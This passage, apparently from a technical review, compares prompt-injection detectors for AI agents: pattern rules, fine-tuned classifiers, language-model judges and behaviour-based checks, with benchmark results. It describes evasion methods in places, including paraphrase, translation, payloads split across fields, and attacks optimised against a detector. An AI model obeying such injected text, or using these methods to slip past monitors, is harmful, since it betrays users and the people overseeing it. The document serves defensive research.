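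A pattern rule also gives the same result for the same text every time. Munirathinam left a fine-tuned classifier out of one comparison because its output varied between runs and between processors. When a pattern rule flags a harmless email, the developer can find the line responsible and change it. A payload can still evade a pattern rule, but the rule only matches text and doesn't follow any instructions in it.

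### Paraphrase, translation and splitting

Grammar doesn't separate an attack from ordinary English prose. "Send the agenda to Dana" has the same structure whether the user, a colleague or an attacker wrote it. A pattern can only capture wording that attackers have used before, so its score depends heavily on how often a test repeats that wording. The table shows results for regular expressions alone. Corll's results are for his 75 patterns, and the rest are for Munirathinam's tool.

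| Test set | Attacks caught | Benign texts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| deepset | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 0 of 56 |
| Corll's test set | about 35 of 248 (14.1%) | not stated |
| Texts from AgentDojo | 17 of 35 (48.6%) | 11 of 97 |
| Garak | 3,294 of 5,968 (55.2%) | none tested |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 128 of 200 (64.0%) | 0 of 8 |
| InjecAgent | 1,796 of 2,108 (85.2%) | none tested |
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 (97.8%) | none tested |

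Corll and Munirathinam each tested their own tools, and the tests included too few benign texts to say much about false alarms. Corll also reports that 99.2% of the texts his patterns flagged were attacks. Because the patterns caught only about 35 attacks, that figure would be 100% with no false alarms and about 97% with one, so one of his numbers must be wrong.

Open-Prompt-Injection shows most clearly what triggers the rules, because it combines the same payloads with five different ways of introducing them. Munirathinam's rules caught every attack in the two versions that tell the model to ignore its instructions, but only 40% in each of the other three. Across three of the benchmarks, he reports detection rates of about 92% for explicit overrides, 99% for data theft and 37% for subtler injections. Data theft is probably easier to catch because the payload often has to include an address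 or an account number.

He concludes that subtle injections impose a structural ceiling on all input-side detection, but his results don't establish that. He ran the same regular expressions on all three benchmarks, so the agreement between the benchmarks could just reflect the limits of his rules. Detection within the subtle category also ranged from 11.7% to 75.4%. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) found that a fine-tuned classifier did substantially better than regular expressions at the same task.

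A translated attack gets past a pattern unless someone has written a version of the pattern for that language. The payment scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* covers six languages besides English, so an attacker can still use many others. Corll's test set includes Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which may account for some of the misses. Translation can also make an attack less effective. When Google DeepMind's researchers translated their English attacks on Gemini 2.0 into four other languages, the success rate fell for 74% of the attacks.

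An attacker can also split a message into fragments. If a calendar event's title ends with "please send the" and its description begins with "agenda to Dana", a filter that scans each field separately never checks the whole request, but the agent reads both fields. The payment scanner catches only some of these cases. To catch the rest, it would have to join the fragments before scanning.

### Articles about injections

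A security newsletter might warn readers that attackers often tell a model to ignore its previous instructions. If a user asks an agent to summarise it, a pattern rule flags the warning and may block the whole newsletter. Exempting text inside quotation marks or code blocks wouldn't help much, since an attacker can add those too.

Corll measured this error on 2,386 security documents that quote or discuss attacks. He tested a simple trained classifier that scores short runs of characters, not his regular expressions, and it flagged 51.9% of the documents. The smallest Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 21.3%, so using a language model reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

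### Jobs that suit rules

Rules suit attacks that people copy. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the confirmed injections. Phrase matching had selected those injections in the first place, so the share among all injections on the web is probably lower, but a short list of patterns would still remove a lot of crude attacks at almost no cost. Developers can therefore run rules as the first stage of a pipeline and leave the rest to slower detectors. (Munirathinam also counts AgentWatcher as a rule-based monitor, but a language model reads its rules.)

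Rule-based filters are even better suited to detecting hidden characters. There is no reason for an ordinary email to contain a sentence in invisible tags, so a filter can flag the characters without decoding them.

Rules also work well for fields with a fixed format. If a tool should return a date or an amount, the filter can reject anything that doesn't parse as one, which leaves an attacker no room for a sentence. HTTP headers, the fields a server sends along with a page, are less strict but still predictable. Khodayari and colleagues found 5,408 injections in headers. They counted every match as a real injection because standard headers are very unlikely to contain the phrases they searched for.

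## Fine-tuned classifiers: how they are trained and how they perform on agent inputs

A fine-tuned classifier learns to recognise injections from thousands of labelled texts, so nobody has to list the phrases in advance. It can catch a paraphrase that a pattern rule would miss. However, it may learn to rely on an incidental feature that separates the two labels in its training data, such as a single word or the layout of a document.

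### How an encoder scores a text

Developers build most of these detectors on an encoder, a language model that turns text into numbers instead of writing a reply. Many use Microsoft's DeBERTa, and some newer detectors use ModernBERT, which accepts longer inputs. The encoder has already learned much about language from ordinary text, so developers only have to adapt, or fine-tune, it to detect prompt injections.

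The encoder splits the text into tokens and computes a vector for each one, taking into account the tokens on both sides. A small output layer then takes the vector of a marker token at the start of the text and produces two numbers, $z_b$ for benign and $z_i$ for injected. The softmax function converts these into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_b} + e^{z_i}}.$$

With $z_b = 1$ and $z_i = 3$, the score is 0.88. A payload with the right wording can lower the score, but it can't make the model output the answer "safe", because the model doesn't generate text.

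During training, a program compares each score with the correct label and calculates the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if the text is injected} \\ -\log(1-p) & \text{if the text is benign.} \end{cases}$$

A score of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13 if the text is an injection and 2.13 if it is benign. The program adjusts the encoder and the output layer to reduce the average loss, so confident mistakes influence the model most. The developer picks the threshold after training.

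Encoders can process only a limited amount of text at once, typically 512 tokens for detectors built on DeBERTa. A 5,000-token web page is about ten times that limit. Truncating the page leaves about 90% of it unchecked, and an attacker can put the payload there. The alternative is to split the page into segments, score each one and keep the highest score. This covers the whole page but creates more chances for a false alarm. If the detector flags each benign segment independently with a probability of 0.5%, it will flag $1 - 0.995^{10}$, or about 5%, of benign ten-segment pages.

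A cut can also split a payload. Sheltron, one of the detectors in Liu's comparison, uses overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens that start every 768 tokens, so any payload of up to 256 tokens fits inside at least one window. In its documentation for the Prompt Guard models, Meta tells developers to split long inputs into 512-token segments. Liu truncated the inputs to PIGuard and the Protect AI detectors, in line with their documentation, though a developer could easily split the inputs instead.

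### Prompt Guard 2

The first version of Prompt Guard passed only 3 of the 339 harmless NotInject sentences. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) say in *LlamaFirewall* that it was meant to detect any attempt to change a model's goal, and that it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. Meta therefore narrowed Prompt Guard 2 to explicit techniques, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, requests to play an unrestricted character, and text that imitates the special formatting around system messages. Attackers often reuse these techniques, so a small model can learn them. The polite request in the calendar event and the emails with false claims of authority use none of them, and Prompt Guard 2 did little better than chance on those emails.

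Meta released two sizes, named 86M and 22M for their parameter counts in millions. Liu lists them as 279 million and 71 million, probably because Meta's counts leave out the large table that converts tokens into vectors. The larger one uses a multilingual version of DeBERTa. Meta trained both on a bigger collection than before, including benign web pages, ordinary user prompts, known attacks and new attacks from tests of the earlier version. It also changed how the models split text into tokens, to make it harder for attackers to disguise a phrase with extra spaces or broken-up words.

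The other change was to the loss. Softmax depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so outputs of 8 and 2 give exactly the same score as 3 and −3. The larger outputs may mean that the text is closer to what the model saw in training, and softmax discards that information. Researchers who study unfamiliar inputs keep it by calculating an energy,

$$E = -\log\left(e^{z_b} + e^{z_i}\right),$$

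which is about −8 in the first case and −3 in the second. Meta added a term based on this idea to the cross-entropy loss. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe it as a penalty on overly confident negative predictions for benign prompts, and say that it makes false alarms on unfamiliar benign text less likely.

On a private English test set from sources that Meta had not used in training, the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of attacks at 1% FPR. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5% and the smaller one 88.7%. The AUROCs barely differed, and the first Prompt Guard's was slightly higher than the larger new model's (0.987 against 0.980), so comparing AUROCs alone would miss the improvement at 1% FPR.

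Part of the improvement may come from the choice of target, since the test set contains only the explicit techniques that Meta had chosen to focus on. Chennabasappa and colleagues credit the new loss function, but they compare complete models that also differ in scope, data and tokenisation.

Chennabasappa and colleagues also ran the detectors on recorded AgentDojo sessions from ten language models. Without a defence, 17.6% of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 47.7% of tasks. With the larger Prompt Guard 2, those figures were 7.5% and 47.0%. All the attacks used one template, which presents the attacker's request as an important message. They warn that the detector may not be enough on its own against more varied attacks.

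### PIGuard

Li and Liu built PIGuard, originally called InjecGuard, on DeBERTa and checked every token in its vocabulary for bias. They trained it on 61,089 benign texts and 15,666 injections, most of them from 20 public datasets. These datasets had few attacks in formats such as CSV files, so Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini write 435 more injections in 17 formats, including emails, JSON, HTML and log files.

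The new injections made up well under 1% of the training data, but adding them raised detection on the two attack datasets from 70.17% to 75.95% and lowered accuracy on the NotInject sentences from 75.22% to 64.31%. The bias check later raised that accuracy to 87.32%, but about half of this gain only reversed the earlier drop. Without the new injections, the same correction brought accuracy on NotInject to 89.38%, but detection was only 71.57%.

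Li and Liu had to retrain the model from scratch to get this benefit. When they continued training the biased model on the new harmless sentences, accuracy on NotInject reached only 68.14%. They also tried a general method for removing such shortcuts, which did almost as well on NotInject (86.73%) but reduced detection to 65.53%.

Their check tests one token at a time, so it can find a word that sets off the detector by itself but not a layout that does. PIGuard's false alarm on the password message, for instance, came from a short record with none of the usual trigger words. The 435 added texts may be part of the reason. All of them were injections and many were in structured formats, so the model could have learned to associate structure with attacks, though nobody seems to have tested this.

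### Why a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high

At 1% FPR, false alarms add up even in a task much shorter than the earlier example with 200 tool outputs. If they are independent, the probability of at least one in 20 benign outputs is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18,$$

so the detector blocks 18% of harmless tasks. At an FPR of 0.1%, it would block about 2%.

Most alarms would also be false. Suppose that one output in 1,000 contains an injection and that the detector has a TPR of 70% at 1% FPR, which is close to Prompt Guard 2's result on AgentDojo. Of 100,000 outputs, 100 are injected, and the detector catches 70 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 benign outputs, or 999. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

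$$\frac{70}{70 + 999} \approx 6.5\%.$$

A person reviewing these alarms will find about 14 false ones for every real one, and may well start approving them without looking. Lowering the FPR to 0.1% at the same TPR would make about 41% of alarms correct, while a perfect TPR at 1% FPR would raise the share to only about 9%.

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani et al., 2025) makes the same argument about base rates and concludes that developers should choose an acceptable FPR, set the threshold to match, and then measure how many attacks the detector catches. Jacob and colleagues tested the first Prompt Guard this way. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of injections and flagged 2.9% of benign texts. Reducing the FPR to about 1% required raising the threshold to 0.99988, at which it caught 12.8% of injections. Meta had reported 71% at the same FPR on its own tests. Some of the gap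 could be because Jacob and colleagues counted only the texts that Prompt Guard labelled as injections, and not those it labelled as jailbreaks.

They also trained their own detectors on about 10,000 benign texts and 10,000 injections. The table compares three of these with two earlier detectors on their test set.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
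| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| PromptShield, on DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield, on FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| PromptShield, on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

InjecGuard has a much lower AUROC than Prompt Guard but catches more attacks at 1% FPR. FLAN-T5-base has a slightly lower AUROC than DeBERTa but catches far more attacks at that rate. The best result comes from the largest model, which isn't an encoder and has roughly 40 times as many parameters as DeBERTa. Larger models don't always do better, though, since a larger version of FLAN-T5 catches only 55.6% of attacks at 1% FPR.

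More training data helped at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), where the Llama detector caught 62.0% when trained on 1,000 examples and 94.8% when trained on 20,000. At the strictest setting, an FPR of 0.05%, it did no better with 20,000 examples (47.5%) than with 5,000 (50.7%).

The test also favoured the PromptShield detectors. Many of the attacks in the training and test sets came from the same four templates, although Jacob and colleagues used different source texts for each set and different phrases to introduce the attacks. They also set the thresholds on the test data, and say they should have used separate data.

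### Fifteen detectors on tool outputs

Jacob and colleagues left function calling out of their tests, so their results don't cover the records and confirmations that tools return to an agent. Liu's study covers these outputs. He took the most downloaded injection detectors on Hugging Face and added several released in 2026 for use with agents. He dropped two of the popular ones because they flagged every benign README passage he gave them.

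To get realistic benign inputs, he used two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, the second of which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. An ordinary program made the calls and recorded what the tools returned, so no language model's mistakes could affect the result. Every output was benign because nobody had planted an attack. AgentDojo gave him 339 outputs, and τ-bench gave him another 1,533, in JSON.

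For the injected outputs, he put attack text wherever an attacker could write in AgentDojo's simulated data, repeated the same calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean run. He had first searched the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats long strings, so the search labelled every output with one of the most important attack templates as benign. Correct detections of those outputs would have looked like false alarms.

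τ-bench has no built-in place for an attack, so Liu used product names, which a marketplace seller could write. He added 62 attack instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, and obtained 584 injected outputs. He also ran the detectors on BIPIA, with 1,200 benign texts and 2,435 injected ones.

In the table below, the blocked-task columns count harmless tasks with at least one false alarm at each detector's default threshold. The attacks-caught columns use the threshold that gives the detector a 1% FPR on that benchmark.

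| Detector | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench tasks blocked | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 1.6% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 67.7% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
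| Qualifire Sentinel | 3.1% | 61.1% | 0.0% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 60.9% | 0.0% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| TestSavant-L | 10.3% | 27.8% | 3.4% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 97.9% | 23.4% | 99.6% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 7.2% | 20.8% | 1.2% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 53.6% | 9.5% | 9.3% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
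| Protect AI v2-small | 34.0% | 7.6% | 2.8% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 20.9% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Protect AI v1 | 12.4% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| Protect AI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A detector that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other. Liu measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of detector pairs ranked in the same order on both benchmarks minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The correlation for false-positive rates was 0.67, so roughly five pairs in six were ranked in the same order.

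A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary prose is a poor guide to its rate on agent tool outputs. Protect AI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but it flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's benign outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. It would have blocked 69.1% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. A developer can easily check for this problem, without any attacks, by running the detector on their own agent's tool outputs.

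Detection rates varied much more between benchmarks. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA, catching 95.1% of attacks, but thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo, catching 2.1%. Prismor was among the best on AgentDojo and among the worst on τ-bench, and Sheltron did the reverse. The rank correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. None of these correlations is statistically significant, but fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

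PIGuard fails on AgentDojo because it gives some benign outputs very high scores. At its default threshold, it catches 73.1% of attacks but also flags 20.0% of benign outputs. Raising the threshold enough to let 99% of benign outputs through also lets nearly all the attacks through.

The AgentDojo figures may still overstate how well some detectors perform. Liu ran the same 339 tool calls with three attack templates and counted the outputs that stayed unchanged as benign. The 585 benign outputs are therefore 195 outputs counted three times, and the 1% threshold depends on about two of them. The set lacks clean versions of the other 144 outputs, which are the ones an attacker can write in. These seem harder to classify correctly, since PIGuard flags 29.5% of all 339 clean outputs, which implies about 42% of the 144. Letting 99% of them through might require an even higher threshold. The τ-bench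 figures don't have this problem, because the benign set there includes the clean product pages.

### What the detectors had seen in training

Liu notes that a 2025 Mozilla.ai comparison of open-source detectors used BIPIA's emails and tables and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injections. But Liu found 1,116 BIPIA texts in PIGuard's published training data, including complete emails, tables and programming answers, with and without attacks.

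BIPIA divides its attack strings into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's training data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half and none from the test half, so its developers had followed the usual rules. But the split made almost no difference. PIGuard caught 97.9% of attacks when Liu used both halves and 95.1% when he used only the test half. The test attacks resembled the training attacks and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. PIGuard's training data also included 31% of BIPIA's clean emails.

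PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu had put into τ-bench's product names. In the training data, they appeared in short prompts of about 180 characters, paired with a generic task, rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Training on the attack strings therefore gave no apparent advantage, though nine unseen attacks is a small sample.

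Horizon-Labs publishes the script that assembles its training data. Liu searched the five sources that contain attacks on agents and found no attack strings from BIPIA or InjecAgent and no AgentDojo templates. The sources do contain other instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and Horizon-Labs had the best results on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that have the same form as its training inputs, and that training on the exact attack strings matters much less.

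This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison with Horizon-Labs isn't a controlled experiment, because that detector is also newer than PIGuard and reads up to 2,048 tokens at a time instead of 512. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent inputs too, but it caught only 20.1% of the AgentDojo attacks. Prompt Guard 2 did well on AgentDojo, although its documentation doesn't mention training on agent inputs.

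The wording of the attacks explains some of these exceptions. AgentDojo's templates address the model directly and tell it to ignore its instructions or read an important message. Prismor was trained on injections typed as prompts, and Liu suggests that this is why it catches AgentDojo's attacks but misses the plainer ones in τ-bench and BIPIA. The same would apply to Prompt Guard 2, which Meta designed to find such phrases. The form of an input therefore includes both the document around the attack and the style of the attack, and familiarity with either can help a detector.

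The audit looks only for exact copies, ignoring capitals and spacing, so it would miss a paraphrase. It also couldn't cover the other thirteen detectors, because their developers don't publish enough for anyone to check the training data.

### Holding out whole datasets

If a detector learns the form of its training data, a test on held-out examples from the same sources will overestimate its performance. Fomin (2026) measured the size of this error in *When Benchmarks Lie*, an ICLR workshop paper. He collected 18 datasets of attacks and benign prompts, about 105,000 texts in all, and evaluated classifiers in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, he split every dataset between training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, he trained on all the datasets except one and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset.

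His classifiers are linear probes on a language model's activations, not encoders like PIGuard and Prompt Guard, so the exact numbers may not apply to those two. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, the AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. The drop was much larger on some datasets than on others. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a protected password, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when the probe had not trained on other Mosscap examples. On another dataset, Safeguard, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

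Six datasets contained only attacks and five contained only benign texts, so a classifier could label these texts correctly just by recognising their source. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source, and it was right 96.6% of the time. But he doesn't claim that this causes the drop. When he removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features replaced them. The drop also appeared on datasets that mix attacks and benign texts. None of the seven standard techniques he tried for making a classifier less dependent on its sources eliminated the drop.

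Detection also depended on the language model. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent attacks, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

Fomin also ran some existing text classifiers on his collection. Protect AI v2 caught 8% of indirect injections with a false positive rate (FPR) of 4.2%, and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% with an FPR of 0.4%. A classifier from deepset detected 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of benign texts. Liu left this classifier and one other detector out of his comparison.

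### Detection by attack goal

An overall detection rate can hide a type of attack that a detector almost never catches. Liu divided the BIPIA results into the benchmark's original five groups, with each detector set to its own 1% threshold. Only PIGuard did well on all five, which is unsurprising given its training data.

PIGuard caught 93% of task-irrelevant attacks, which are unrelated and usually harmless requests. The first version of Prompt Guard came next with 39%, and no other detector caught more than 20%. Meta replaced that version because its target was too broad. Prompt Guard 2 has a narrower target and so catches fewer of these attacks, but it is a far better choice than the first version on both agent benchmarks.

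In two of the other groups, Sheltron caught 87% of task-relevant attacks, which change how the model answers the user's question, and 88% of targeted attacks, such as advertising. It caught only 16% of active code attacks, in which the injected code interferes with a system instead of just collecting information. A developer could not infer this weakness from Sheltron's overall rate of 57.2% alone.

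How much a detector's gaps matter depends on the agent. Someone may not care if an injection makes an agent add a limerick to its answer, but a coding assistant that uses Sheltron would be exposed to the attacks that could do the most damage. The AgentDojo results can't help with choosing between detectors on this basis, because all its attacks aim at actions. Liu also tested two general-purpose language models as judges. They had gaps of their own and caught fewer attacks on the agent benchmarks than the best dedicated detectors.

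### Formatting, simulated tools and fixed attacks

Since form matters so much, one remedy is to reformat the tool output before passing it to the detector. AgentDojo formats its outputs in YAML, which puts a label such as "message" in front of each value. When Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's FPR at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. This is a simple improvement for anyone who already uses PIGuard at that threshold. With the threshold set for a 1% FPR, however, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of attacks without the labels.

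Sheltron lets the developer state where a text came from. When Liu marked the outputs as tool results instead of using the general category, Sheltron's false positive rate (FPR) on τ-bench dropped from 85.6% to 4.4%. But at 1% FPR, it caught fewer AgentDojo attacks with the tool-result setting (20.1%) than with the general one (30.3%).

Both agent benchmarks use simulated tools that return short, tidy records. Real tools return long web pages and inconsistent records, so false-alarm rates in a working agent could be quite different. Real outputs may also contain instructions that the agent should follow. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) gives the example of a website that asks for a code it has sent to the user's inbox, where the agent must comply to finish the task. A detector that has learned to flag instructions in tool outputs would make more mistakes on such a site than on AgentDojo's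 password confirmation.

The τ-bench attacks are also unusual in that each is a full instruction inside a product name. The instruction probably stands out more there than it would in a long review, which could be one reason Horizon-Labs caught all 584. Liu accepts that placing the instructions elsewhere might have favoured other detectors.

He also describes all his detection rates as upper bounds, because the attacks came from public benchmarks and nobody had rewritten them to get past a particular detector, as a real attacker could.

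## Language models as judges, and hybrid pipelines

A judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts to decide whether a text contains an injection. It doesn't have to be trained on collected attacks, so it avoids PIGuard's problem of learning what one benchmark's emails look like. A developer can also change its definition of an injection by rewriting a sentence. But a judge is much larger and slower than an encoder. It also processes the payload as part of its own prompt, so it may follow the instructions in it.

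### A score from "Yes" and "No"

A judge's prompt usually contains instructions that explain what counts as an injection, the text to check, and a question with a fixed set of answers. The developer can simply let the model write its answer, but a written "yes" or "no" leaves no threshold to adjust. Liu instead read the probabilities that the model gave to the possible first words of its answer and calculated

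$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 30%, "No" 10% and other words the remaining 60%, the score is 0.75. Models treat spellings such as "Yes" and "yes" as different tokens, so Liu added their probabilities together. The developer can use the result like an encoder's score and set the threshold for a 1% FPR. This method takes one pass through the model, but the model doesn't write out any reasoning first, which loses part of the benefit of using a large model.

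Liu gave his judges the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for, which is the off-task definition of an injection. Such a judge could flag the calendar event because listing Thursday's meetings doesn't involve forwarding old emails, even though the injected sentence contains no suspicious phrase.

At 1% FPR, a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B detected 57.4% of the AgentDojo attacks and 54.3% of the τ-bench attacks. One based on Llama 3.1 8B detected 55.3% and 78.3%, respectively. Llama's training data ends six months before AgentDojo came out, so it can't have memorised the attacks. These are respectable results for models not trained for the task, but Horizon-Labs detected 82.2% and 100.0% with about 1/25 as many parameters.

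Giving a small classifier the user's request doesn't automatically help it. Sheltron has an input field that accepts the request, but when Liu filled it in, the false alarm rate at the default threshold rose from 10.6% to 26.0% on AgentDojo's clean outputs and from 4.4% to 69.7% on τ-bench's. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the inputs may just have been unlike its training data.

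The wording of the judge's prompt probably matters a lot. On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught 69% of passive code attacks and 61% of active ones, but only 1% of attacks that change how the model answers the user's question. Liu's prompt asked about actions and told the judge not to flag ordinary requests between people, so the judge may not have treated an instruction to write the answer backwards as relevant. A broader prompt might catch more of these attacks but also flag more harmless text. Liu tried only one prompt and didn't measure either effect.

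### CourtGuard

A single judge may settle on a verdict before it has considered the alternative. Wu and Maslowski (2025), in *CourtGuard*, tried to prevent this by using three model calls. One argues that the text is benign, another argues that it is an injection, and a third reads both arguments and decides. They compared this with a single judge, the Direct Detector, using three small open models.

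The researchers adjusted both sets of prompts on 19 examples with Gemma, then reused them for the other two models. The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which people tried to trick an email assistant, and from Qualifire, a collection of jailbreaks and benign prompts.

| Model and system | LLMail-Inject attacks caught | NotInject sentences passed | Qualifire jailbreaks caught | Qualifire benign prompts passed |
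| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B, single judge | 95.68% | 58.48% | 98.59% | 41.86% |
| Gemma 3 12B, CourtGuard | 73.81% | 73.64% | 64.68% | 48.48% |
| Llama 3.3 8B, single judge | 59.82% | 90.61% | 59.78% | 86.67% |
| Llama 3.3 8B, CourtGuard | 14.88% | 94.55% | 33.52% | 88.20% |
| Phi-4-mini, single judge | 17.42% | 99.09% | 48.12% | 94.57% |
| Phi-4-mini, CourtGuard | 25.63% | 99.09% | 32.22% | 96.77% |

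CourtGuard raised fewer false alarms than a single judge in every comparison except one tie, but it usually caught fewer attacks as well. Some of this could be because CourtGuard is more reluctant to flag prompts, which would be like raising the threshold. With Gemma and Llama, though, it missed more attacks than that would explain. Gemma's single judge flagged 58.14% of Qualifire's benign prompts and CourtGuard flagged 51.52%. Discarding 11.4% of the single judge's alarms at random would have reduced its false alarms by the same amount and still caught about 87% of the jailbreaks, compared with CourtGuard's 65%. The same calculation for Llama gives 53%, compared with CourtGuard's 34%. With Phi, CourtGuard did slightly better than random discarding, catching 32% of the jailbreaks compared with 29%, and it also caught more of the emails.

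Wu and Maslowski conclude that the single judge is the better detector overall. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was higher for all three models, though only by 0.21 percentage points for Gemma. That small gap may be a mistake, because their tables give two different detection rates for Gemma with CourtGuard on Qualifire, 64.68% and 83.10%.

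Based on the outputs, the CourtGuard paper suggests that the single judge often assumes an answer at the start, perhaps drawing on things it learned about attacks in training but doesn't put into words. CourtGuard makes the model spell out a case for each side, and a small model may not reason well enough to choose correctly between them. Alternatively, the model may be persuaded by a fluent defence of an attack. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

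The single judge's results depended heavily on the model behind it. With the same prompt, Gemma caught 96% of the email attacks and flagged about 42% of the harmless NotInject sentences, while Phi caught 17% and flagged about 1%. A developer who replaces the model therefore has to test the judge again.

### DataSentinel

Other detectors don't ask a model for its opinion. They give it a simple job, add the untrusted text, and check whether it still does the job. In known-answer detection, the job is to repeat a secret string, such as seven random letters, while ignoring the text that follows. If the text contains an instruction and the model follows it, the string will be missing from the reply. Formally, with a detection model $g$, an instruction $s_d$ that contains the secret $k$, and an untrusted text $x$, the detector flags $x$ if

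$$k \notin g(s_d \,\|\, x).$$

The attacker may know the method but not the string. Jia and colleagues list this method among the early detectors that a previous benchmark found weak even against known attacks. One reason is that a model that resists injections will repeat the string even when the input contains one, so more robust models are worse detectors.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore trained the detection model to be more vulnerable. (The first author is Yupei Liu, who is not the Liu of the fifteen-detector comparison.) They set this up as a game between an attacker and a defender. Let $\ell(k, g(\cdot))$ be a loss that is small when the model is likely to output the secret. The simulated attacker looks for a contaminated text $x_c$ that minimises

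$$\ell(k, g(s_d \,\|\, x_c)) + \alpha\,\ell(r_e, f(s_t \,\|\, x_c)),$$

where $f$ is the model that the application uses, $s_t$ is the user's instruction and $r_e$ is the response the attacker wants. The text has to let the detector repeat the secret and still take over the application. The defender then adjusts $g$ to minimise the average of

$$-\ell(k, g(s_d \,\|\, x_c)) + \beta\,\ell(k, g(s_d \,\|\, x_t)),$$

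which makes the model lose the secret when the text is contaminated and keep it when the text $x_t$ is clean. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two goals on each side. Training alternates between the two steps for three rounds and takes about three hours on one GPU.

On seven standard language tasks, including spam detection and summarisation, DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of attacks of any kind. The untrained version, also using Mistral-7B, flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of optimised attacks. Liu and colleagues also used Mistral-7B as an ordinary judge, asking it whether each text contained injected instructions, and it flagged 89% to 100% of the clean texts. The model's behaviour was a much better guide than its answers on these texts, though a stronger model or a more careful question would probably have narrowed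 the gap.

Liu and colleagues also wrote and optimised attacks specifically against DataSentinel. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these, except when the user's task and the attacker's were both sentiment analysis, where it missed 87%. An attacker who only wants a different answer to the same question doesn't need to give a competing instruction, so the text may not distract the detection model. The false refund policy is a similar case.

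DataSentinel was tested mostly on short texts, and it performs worse on longer ones. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with DataSentinel, tested it on attack-free long documents and web pages. The score on a passage-finding task fell from 1.00 to 0.08, and the share of correct actions on web-agent tasks fell from 99% to 42%. The model presumably fails to repeat the secret after a long text, which looks like the problem that fine-tuned classifiers have with unfamiliar forms of input.

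### MELON

MELON also tests what a model does, but it uses the agent itself. The method relies on the fact that a hijacked agent's next action depends mainly on the attacker's text and very little on the user's request. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, express this as

$$P(A_{t+1} \mid T_u, A_{1:t}, O_{1:t}) \approx P(A_{t+1} \mid O_{1:t}),$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t}$ are the agent's actions so far and $O_{1:t}$ are the tool outputs. In normal operation, removing the user's task should change the next action a lot.

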